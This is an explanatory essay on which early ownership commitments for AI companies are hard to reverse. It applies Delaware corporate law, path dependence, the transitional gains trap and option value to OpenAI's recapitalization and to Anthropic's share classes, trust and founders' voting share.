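# Which early commitments on AI ownership are hard to reverse and which stay revisable

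## What makes an ownership arrangement hard to reverse

An ownership arrangement determines who owns a company or an asset, who makes decisions about it and who receives the money it earns. Companies and governments are now making such arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, converted its investors' capped claims on profit into ordinary shares in 2025. Its rival Anthropic has given some of its shares special voting powers, and the US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

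An ordinary vote or a new law is enough to undo some ownership arrangements. Others can last for decades, because the people who would have to agree to a change profit from the current arrangement, or because changing it means buying them out. How hard an arrangement is to reverse depends partly on company law and partly on who holds the shares, what they paid and what they have built that depends on them.

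### Shares, charters and votes

A share carries two kinds of right. Economic rights are its claim on dividends and on the value of the company. Control rights are the power to vote, appoint directors or block decisions. A company can give these to different people. Delaware, the US state whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, allows classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers, under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter. It also allows a class's rights to depend on an outside event, so a founder's extra votes can have an expiry clause, which company lawyers call a sunset, that ends them on a fixed date or when she leaves. Economic rights don't guarantee a dividend, because directors decide whether the company pays one, and even a large shareholder without votes doesn't control when the money comes.

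The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the document that defines a company's purpose, its share classes and the way to change both. The procedure for changing it stands in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. An amendment starts with the board, which adopts a resolution setting out the change and declaring it advisable. Shareholders cannot begin the process over the directors' heads. They then vote, and the change normally needs a majority of all the outstanding voting stock, so a shareholder who stays at home in effect votes no. (A looser test, more votes for than against, applies when a company listed on a stock exchange only wants to change the number of shares it may issue.)

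An amendment that would change a class's powers, preferences or special rights to its disadvantage also needs the approval of a majority of that class, voting separately, even if its shares normally carry no vote. This requirement is usually the main obstacle to reversing an ownership arrangement. For example, if a founder holds every share of a class with ten votes each, the other shareholders cannot remove those votes by amendment without her consent. A charter may also require more than a majority, and only the same larger vote can repeal such a clause. A two-thirds rule therefore lets anyone with just over a third of the votes block an amendment, including one to remove the rule itself.

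These protections have limits. In 2022 Fox and Snap amended their charters to shield their officers from some claims for damages. Some shareholders argued that this took away a right to sue, so their class was entitled to a separate vote. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024), the court rejected the argument because a right that every shareholder has is not a special right of one class. A company can also leave Delaware. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti of the state's Court of Chancery considered the case of a company whose charter required two thirds of the votes to amend it, while the statute on converting into a Nevada corporation required only a simple majority. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. Whether a supermajority clause covers such a move depends on its wording.

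OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This status is less permanent than its name suggests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Dropping PBC status used to be harder. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* describes an earlier rule under which an existing company needed approval from 90% of each class of shares to become a PBC and two thirds to stop being one. The current code contains neither threshold, so both changes follow the ordinary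 amendment procedure unless the charter sets a higher bar.

### Dilution

An owner's percentage stake can change even when the rights attached to each share do not. Suppose a foundation owns 26 of a company's 100 shares, about the proportion OpenAI's nonprofit parent received in the recapitalization. If the company issues 20 new shares and the foundation buys none, its stake is diluted to 26/120, or 21.7%. If the buyers paid a fair price, the foundation is no poorer on the day, but it has a smaller share of the company's later earnings and of the votes. To get back to 26%, it would have to buy 5.2 shares from other shareholders at whatever price they then ask.

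Directors can issue new shares on their own authority, up to the number the charter authorises. They can also issue warrants, which are rights to receive or buy shares later on terms fixed now. The Delaware Code allows these rights to last indefinitely, so a warrant that seems minor today may change the ownership percentages in ten years.

Dilution can transfer control of a company. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation (PBC) that was running short of cash in early 2025, accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that let them raise their stake from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* why the Court of Chancery dismissed the case in July 2026. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must normally seek the best price for shareholders.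 That duty does not bind PBC directors, because they must weigh other interests as well, and the law protects their decision if it is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. The shareholders had conceded that the directors who approved the deal were independent and had challenged only the search for a better price, so a case with conflicted directors could well end differently. Still, the PBC form did not protect the existing ownership of the company, and it gave this board more freedom to hand over control.

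### Why early choices stick

Legal permission to change an arrangement matters little if the people who hold it don't want to use it. Path dependence is the tendency of an early choice to shape later ones, either because changing course has become expensive or difficult, or because those who benefit from the choice block change. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, traces the idea to the economic historian Paul David's 1985 work, and notes that people have since stretched it to cover almost any process with some increasing returns. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout, so manufacturers built keyboards with it, which led more typists to learn it.

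In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) models people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Early chance events can lock the whole economy into one technology, even if it isn't the best one, and standard taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it.

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates path dependence with an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and this is repeated until the urn is full. The first draw moves one colour from a half to two thirds of the balls. Once there are a hundred in the urn, a single draw moves the proportion by less than a percentage point. The proportion settles at a level nobody could have predicted, and it is easiest to change early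 on. Pierson takes from Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern in practice: high set-up costs, skills that people gain with use, benefits from doing what others do, and the wish to back the likely winner. Company structures plausibly meet at least the first three. Lawyers draft documents around an existing share structure, lenders write contracts that assume it, and employees accept shares issued under it as pay.

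Economists have disputed how much of this matters. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that a bad path is interesting only if someone could have recognised and chosen a better one, and that such mistakes seldom last in markets because an investor who spots the better option can profit by financing it. Pierson accepts that the argument has merit for firms choosing products but denies that it applies to institutions, because nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital for one. Political institutions rarely face competitors, politicians have short time horizons, and the rules for changing rules usually favour the status quo. People with authority can also use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour, a source of lock-in that is absent from Arthur's examples of keyboards and reactors.

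Corporate ownership depends on both markets and law, since shares trade in a market but votes and charters are legal matters. *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance* (Bebchuk and Roe, 1999) gives a worked example of why market forces often do not prevail.

A controlling shareholder owns 50 of a company's 100 shares, and the public owns the rest. With her in control, the company is worth $100, of which she gets $60 and the public $40. She gets more because of private benefits of control, meaning whatever her position brings her beyond what her shares alone would. Conditions then change so that the company would be worth $110 without a controller. If she sold her block to scattered investors, she would receive half of that, or $55. She would lose $5 and the public would gain $15, so she keeps her block, even though the company would be worth $10 more if she sold.

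The public shareholders could pay her $10 to leave and everyone would come out ahead, but each small shareholder does better by letting the others pay. She also can't easily buy them out first at 80 cents a share, because anyone who refuses to sell will own shares worth $1.10 each once the change goes through. The obstacle disappears if the company would be worth more than $120 without her, because her half would then be worth more than $60 and she would leave of her own accord.

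That limit depends heavily on how far the controller's share of the votes exceeds her share of the economic rights. If she owns a fraction k of the shares and her private benefits are B, the gain from change must exceed B × (1 − k)/k before she will accept it. (The 1999 working paper prints the fraction inverted, which makes no difference at 50% but is wrong for other values.) In the example, B is $20 and k is a half, so the gain must exceed $20. If she had the same control and private benefits but only 10% of the shares, the gain would have to exceed $180, taking the company's value from $100 to more than $280 without her. She would therefore reject many changes that she would accept if she owned half the shares.

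Bebchuk and Roe find the same logic in companies without a controlling shareholder, where managers who enjoy their independence resist takeovers that would raise the company's value. They add that owners who did well under the first set of rules have more money and influence when legislators write the next set.

### The transitional gains trap

In all these examples, the person blocking change profits from the arrangement. The economist Gordon Tullock noticed that an arrangement can survive even after the profit has gone. In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), he asked why so many government programmes that favour an industry seem to leave the people in it no better off. His answer was that the price of whatever carries the privilege rises to absorb the gain.

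In a hypothetical city that limits the number of taxi licences, each licence earns its holder an extra $10,000 a year. If investors expect a 5% return, a licence sells for $200,000. The first holder, who received the licence free, sells it and keeps the whole gain. The buyer earns only the 5% he could have earned elsewhere. If the city then abolishes the limit, he loses his $200,000, though he never gained from the policy. A blog post, *No transitional gains traps* (2012), gives Canadian dairy quotas as another case, where eventually no current owner has earned an excess return.

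Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, considers ways to end a licensing privilege. If it is phased out slowly, its price still drops at once, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. He prefers an idea from Dublin, giving established operators new licences that they could sell to newcomers, though he concedes that this only reduces their losses. Kay calls the effects of such licensing irreversible, but that is too strong. In New York, ride-hailing apps later took much of the trade without anyone repealing the old system, and licence prices collapsed. As the theory predicts, drivers who had borrowed to buy licences at peak prices bore much of the loss.

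The trap applies to shares as well as licences. When a company changes its terms in favour of shareholders, the current holders gain. If they then sell to pension funds and small savers at a price that reflects the new terms, a later government that wants to restore the old terms faces millions of people who paid full price for the new ones. That does not by itself mean it owes them compensation. As Kaplow (2003) observes in *Transition Policy*, virtually all legal reform creates losses as well as gains for people who acted under the old rules, and a state that compensated every loser would reform very little. But the buyers have a much stronger complaint than the first holders would have had, and they are a larger group of voters.

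### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is the extra value of a choice that people can still change once they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States, and Claude Henry in France, worked out the idea separately in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of wild land. If a valley may prove valuable and no one can restore it once it is built on, then comparing average costs with average benefits makes building look better than it is. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

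Suppose society will gain 10 from an ownership arrangement if AI develops one way and lose 30 if it develops another, and the two are equally likely. If the arrangement is permanent, its expected value is half of 10 minus half of 30, or −10, and nobody should agree to it. Now suppose society can see which way AI develops and then end the arrangement before the loss of 30 arrives, losing 5 by doing so. It would keep the 10 in the good case and lose only 5 in the bad one, so the expected value is half of 10 minus half of 5, or +2.5. The power to end the arrangement is therefore worth 12.5.

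The expected value depends heavily on the switching cost. At a switching cost of 10, the expected value is zero, and above that the arrangement is again not worth trying, even though a legal way out still exists. A right to cancel also adds no value if it expires before anyone can tell how the arrangement has turned out.

Revisable terms also have a drawback. Investors who know the other side can rewrite the terms will ask for a higher return or keep their money. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the classic historical case in 1989, in *Constitutions and Commitment*. Before the revolution of 1688, English kings could default on their loans or change the terms, and lenders were wary. Afterwards the Crown needed Parliament's consent, and Parliament included many people with wealth to protect. This limit on the Crown's power enabled the state to borrow, and government debt rose from about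 £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The same reasoning applies to promises made to the public. If an AI company can cancel its pledge to share profits in the year the profits arrive, the pledge is worth little to the people it names.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. After 1688, Parliament could still change the terms of the debt, but the king could no longer do so alone and without warning. Investors can put a price on a right that ends after twenty years, or on a buy-back at a formula written into the contract. They fear that the other side will change the terms at will after they have invested. A term that fixes in advance who may reopen an arrangement, when and at what price therefore keeps much of the option value while reducing trust only modestly. It has to be included at the start, before investors have paid for an arrangement without it.

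Four questions follow for any particular arrangement.

- Who must consent to a change? At a Delaware company that means the board, a majority of the votes and any class that would suffer. For a public asset it may be a legislature, or the other party to a contract.
- Who must be paid, and how much? The sum may be a contractual penalty, the market price of the shares or the private benefits that a controller would give up.
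- How widely have the holdings spread? A single controller can refuse, but she can also sign a deal in an afternoon. Thousands of later buyers can't easily bargain with anyone, and most of them paid full price.
- When does the chance to change it end? The deadline may be a date in a contract, but it may equally be a stock market listing or a large issue of new shares, after which the same change needs more people's consent or more money.

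## OpenAI: from capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and expected donors to fund it. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that later mattered to its contract with Microsoft.

By 2018 the board had decided that donations would never cover the cost of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power that AI models need. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general.

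### The cap of 2019

In 2019 OpenAI's board created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what its investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Anything the subsidiary earned beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit, which also took a capped stake in exchange for the assets it transferred. OpenAI told investors that its mission came before profit and that it might never make one.

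A limit of 100 times is very generous. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in a July 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". GeekWire found the email among documents from a later lawsuit. The cap would cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, so they had little reason to resist it in 2019. They would have a strong reason once such success looked likely, which is also when the public stood to gain from the cap.

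Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and received approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors), weighted by how much each had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total. So although Microsoft had no seat on the board, OpenAI could not replace the profit cap without its agreement.

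The nonprofit's board had the legal right to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, but this power proved hard to use because the company could not run if its staff left. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees backed him, and over a weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to hire them, at a cost it estimated at roughly $25 billion. Within five days, after Microsoft's executives had given Altman their views on board candidates, OpenAI announced that he would return with a largely new board.

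### Two plans to replace it

OpenAI's lawyers wrote in 2025 that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because it could not offer them traditional shares they understood. Those who did invest did so on the condition that OpenAI change its structure in the near term. The cap became hard to keep once OpenAI accepted money on that condition, because keeping it then meant breaking with its newest investors as well as disappointing the older ones.

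In December 2024 OpenAI published a first plan, under which a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business and a separate nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which a former OpenAI employee wrote with lawyers and advocates critical of the change, notes that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. Press reports put the nonprofit's stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company.

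Two state attorneys general had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization because its parent was a charity. The parent, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware nonprofit, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. She and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in charge.

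OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. In September its chair said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. The company completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed not to object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

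### What the nonprofit received

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% at closing, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own the same type of ordinary stock, with no profit cap.

The Foundation also has a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in the autumn of 2040. The further the price is above that level at expiry, the more shares the Foundation receives, but OpenAI has not disclosed the formula. Not For Private Gain describes the test as a tenfold rise within 15 years, which would be easier to meet. On OpenAI's wording, the Foundation would receive nothing from the warrant if the price rose twentyfold by 2035 but fell back below the threshold by 2040. The test uses the price per share, so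 growth in the company's total value from selling new shares doesn't count.

A simplified example shows the effect of the exchange. An investor puts $1 billion into a business, with returns capped at 100 times the investment, and the business grows to be worth $500 billion. Under the cap, the investor gets $100 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $400 billion. With a 26% stake and no cap, the other shareholders have $370 billion and the nonprofit has $130 billion, which is $270 billion less than it would get under the cap.

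The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same when V − 100 = 0.26 × V, where V is the final value in billions of dollars, so they break even at about $135 billion. The stake is better below that value, because under the cap the nonprofit receives nothing above its own holding until the investor has reached the cap.

| Final value of the business | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
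|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The example leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's small capped stake, and later investors, who had their own caps. It also treats value as money already paid out, whereas the real cap applied to distributions over many years. Under more realistic assumptions, the nonprofit still gave up most of the value in very large outcomes in return for a share of the value in moderate ones.

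### Whether it was a fair exchange

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, puts the loss to the nonprofit at more than $250 billion and sees a plausible case for over $500 billion. He recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once described a success so large that "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but he sees no reason why that required lifting the cap on returns from money Microsoft and others had already invested. He also doubts that investors would have demanded refunds, since they had bought in at valuations under $200 billion and the company was now worth $500 billion.

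OpenAI defends the restructuring by citing its need for capital. Its lawyers pointed out that Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and that rivals were offering researchers lucrative pay. If OpenAI fell behind, they argued, AGI would end up with companies that have no charitable mission. The attorneys general gave different reasons. Jennings said she had sought to put the safety mission first, keep the nonprofit in control and have it treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Bonta told Fortune that his office had secured concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose.

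The capital argument can be put in numbers. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have allowed investors about $272 billion in total. On that figure, a capped OpenAI worth $402 billion would have left the nonprofit the same $130 billion that it now has from a company worth $500 billion. Removing the cap would therefore have paid for itself if it made the company about a quarter more valuable, which is quite believable for a company short of money. At a value of $5 trillion, the nonprofit's 26% comes to $1.3 trillion, and a capped company worth less than $1.6 trillion would have provided as much. Removing the cap would then need to have more than tripled the company's value. (Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low, and later investments would have added to it. A higher total makes OpenAI's case easier.)

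Microsoft's veto probably explains the concession to existing investors better than the fundraising does. Microsoft could refuse any new structure that left its own returns capped, and Mowshowitz concedes that OpenAI may have given it that much power. The veto doesn't show that the nonprofit received a fair price, and outsiders can't judge that without knowing the old caps and the warrant's formula. Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, but also a loss for the public unless the nonprofit's stake and warrant together come close to what it had before.

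### What the Foundation still controls

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of share, Class N, which only it holds, and does not depend on its 26% stake. While it holds these shares, the Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them at any time. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, agree to a sale of the business, or alter its charter in a way that singles out the Class N shares for harm. If OpenAI issues new ordinary shares, the Foundation's percentage falls, but it keeps these powers.

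Other shareholders have one way to challenge the Foundation. Not For Private Gain reports that under the company's charter a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would still choose the replacements. If each share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining votes must be in favour. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, about 78% would be enough.

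The charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security issues, whereas PBC directors usually have to balance several interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model's risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

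Mowshowitz is reasonably happy with these terms and thinks they matter more than the money, provided they last. Like Not For Private Gain, he has doubts about the people who would enforce them. At closing, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had promised only that one more would leave the company's board within a year. The Foundation can overrule the company's directors, but most of the people who would have to do so are those same directors. The meaning of "safety and security" is also open to argument. If the company classes a launch date or a partnership as an ordinary business decision, the rule about considering only the mission does not apply.

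The warrant may also make the Foundation less cautious. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it rewards speed, since the Foundation gains if the share price grows quickly enough. Testing the price at the end of 15 years gives the Foundation less reason to rush any particular release than a test OpenAI could pass at any time, but the Foundation still has a financial interest in rapid growth.

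### What binds OpenAI, and for how long

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with the nonprofit. It has no expiry date and ends only if both parties consent in writing. The Superior Court in San Francisco decides disputes over it. Jennings's statement of no objection is based on largely the same commitments, and the Delaware announcement gives no end date for them.

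The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. But it lets the Foundation give up its Class N shares whenever its board chooses, and the Foundation would then lose its sole right to appoint directors. It could not get the shares back without the agreement of the company and perhaps of other shareholders.

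California's main safeguard against this is advance notice. The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice must include all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to study it at the nonprofit's expense. He has no veto, so to stop a change he would have to persuade a court that the directors were breaching the memorandum or their duty to the mission, and he could have as little as three weeks to prepare.

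The public cannot enforce any of this directly. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, and Bonta's office had already refused to let Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, bring a case on the state's behalf. Enforcement therefore depends on who holds the two offices. A later attorney general of California could decline to sue, or could agree with OpenAI to end the memorandum without asking the legislature. But Bonta reserved all his rights and relied on OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, so a successor who found that statement false would have grounds to reopen the matter.

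The "OpenAI Charter" is a published statement of principles, not the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. California required the company to publish these principles as its guide. Not For Private Gain points out that the commitment would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it is not there.

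The memorandum also sets no minimum for the Foundation's economic stake. The Foundation can block new Class N shares and most new shares that vote on the election of directors, but the memorandum gives it no general right to block new ordinary stock. The attorneys general thus ensured that the Foundation can keep control for as long as it wants, but they left its share of the profits open to dilution.

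### Microsoft and the declaration of AGI

OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft originally gave Microsoft commercial rights only to technology that came before AGI. If OpenAI reached AGI, its nonprofit would decide what to do with it.

Much then depended on who could declare that AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over seven years. According to documents reported by the news site The Information, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, Microsoft's rights would have lasted until OpenAI could pay those investors in full.

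The agreement that accompanied the recapitalization required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified one. A declaration also mattered much less than before, because Microsoft now kept its rights to models and products through 2032 whether or not they counted as AGI.

Six months later the two companies rewrote the terms again. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. That total is $38 billion, according to a report in The Information cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. Microsoft's licence still lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI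 clause is dead, which is clearly right for the payments because declaring AGI no longer ends them.

These changes were quick because only two parties had to agree and each had something to trade. In October 2025, for instance, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Fixed dates are also easier to apply than a clause that depends on a disputed event. But the public lost out, because the original clause would have returned the most valuable technology to the nonprofit's control. Microsoft's 27% stake still has no end date, unlike the licence and the payments.

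### Could anyone restore the cap?

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* reports that he sought to unwind the conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and win more than $180 billion in damages. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to reject his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the jurors found he had missed a three-year deadline and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims as too late.

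The dispute over when OpenAI's alleged breach occurred shows how hard it is to challenge a change that happens in stages. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Musk argued that the breach was complete only when Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps. OpenAI answered that the for-profit business had existed since 2019, although its own lawyers had written in May 2025 that the capped company was still in place. The jury decided that Musk had known of the conduct he complained about as early as 2021 and so should have sued by 2024 at the latest. That deadline came before the recapitalization that gave every investor ordinary shares. After the verdict, Musk's lawyer indicated that they would appeal.

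Without a court order, a new cap would require amending the company's charter. The Foundation appoints the directors, so it could have them propose an amendment, but a majority of the votes would have to approve it. The Foundation held only 26% at closing, so it would need votes from Microsoft, employees or other investors, who would be giving up part of their own profits. It could instead buy more shares, but that would be very expensive. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives a valuation of $852 billion for June 2026. At that price, even if the Foundation still had 26%, raising its stake to half of the company would cost about $204 billion, nearly as much as its existing stake would be worth.

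Removing the cap took more than a year, and the attorneys general forced OpenAI to abandon its first plan. But everyone with a financial claim and the power to refuse received something for agreeing. Microsoft was freed from its cap, and the Foundation received its stake and warrant. The public, whose claim to the largest profits was at issue, had no vote and depended on the two attorneys general, who negotiated mainly over control. Restoring the cap would require consent from shareholders who would get nothing in return. Some of them bought in after the change at prices that already included the uncapped profits, so they are also caught in the transitional gains trap.

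Legislators could still tax very large profits. OpenAI could give shares away, as it has offered to do with a 5% stake for the public. It could also adopt a windfall clause, an advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Each measure would partly make up for the loss of the profit cap, but none would restore the nonprofit's old claim to all profits above a limit.

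A stock market listing would make the change even harder to reverse. OpenAI filed confidential papers for an initial public offering (IPO), its first public sale of shares, in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Later that month Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, wrote that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 but gave a different reason, saying that OpenAI had work to do on safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). In early November Brockman said that the company expects to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Until OpenAI lists, anyone who wants to renegotiate the distribution of profits can do so mainly with Microsoft, the large private investors and the staff. Afterwards the shareholders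 would also include members of the public who had no part in the 2025 bargain, and the offering could dilute the Foundation's stake.

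## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and a stock market listing

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Like OpenAI's business, it is a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent and never capped its investors' returns. Two bodies hold most of the control rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. The Founder LLC, a limited liability company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, has just over half the votes on matters put to shareholders generally.

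### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed nine days before trading began, describes five classes of common stock, of which only Class A was for sale to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also sees the New York Times as an influence on the share structure.

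| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Economic rights | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes | Does not convert into another class |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None | No expiry date |
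| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Lapses when too few founders remain |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None | A holder who joins a rival loses it |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the sale and Google 13.4%, before extra shares sold through the banks slightly diluted both stakes. Both hold Class N shares, so two of the largest outside investors have no say in general votes, though they have other rights under their supply and financing contracts. OpenAI also has a Class N, but there it gives the OpenAI Foundation its control.

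The number of votes carried by the single Class F share rises as the company issues Class A shares. If Class A holders have 10 billion votes, the Founder LLC has about 10.04 billion. If the company issues another billion Class A shares, the LLC's votes rise to about 11.04 billion. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that dilution therefore cannot erode the founders' majority, even if they own far less than half of the company by value.

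The founders control the LLC's votes only if a majority of those still in it agree on how to vote. Otherwise, the LLC generally has to divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. For example, a proposal with 60% of the Class A votes would pass with 60% overall.

The founders also have influence over part of the remaining 49.9%. They can vote any Class A shares they own, and two charities have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable authority to vote their stock. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the charities' agreements are among the 33 exhibits to the company's first public filing.

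### When the founders' share ends

Class F has an expiry clause but no fixed end date. The share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so it could last for decades if three stay. If four founders left, the other three would still have 50.1% of the general vote, and two of them would be a majority that could decide how the LLC votes.

Anyone who wanted to end it sooner would need the founders' agreement, because the founders hold a majority of the general vote and the only Class F share. Buying them out would also be expensive. If they own 10% of the company between them, then by Bebchuk and Roe's formula they would gain from giving up control only if doing so raised the company's value by more than nine times the private value of that control.

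When the founders' share lapses, the founders will lose control and Class A holders will have the whole general vote. Class A holders will elect only three of the seven directors, however, because the Trust will still elect the other four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### How the Trust gained its seats

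Anthropic created Class T when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The Trust was to elect a growing number of directors, reaching a majority of the board by 2027. The timetable depended partly on fundraising, since the charter text quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* refers to the date when the board finds that the company has raised $6 billion. Anthropic had passed that sum well before the end of 2024.

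Investors who bought into Anthropic during those years accepted that they would later lose their board majority. OpenAI's investors had likewise accepted a profit cap when it was unlikely to cost them anything. Unlike the cap, the concession at Anthropic took effect. Zinner dates the Trust's right to elect four of the seven directors to February 2026.

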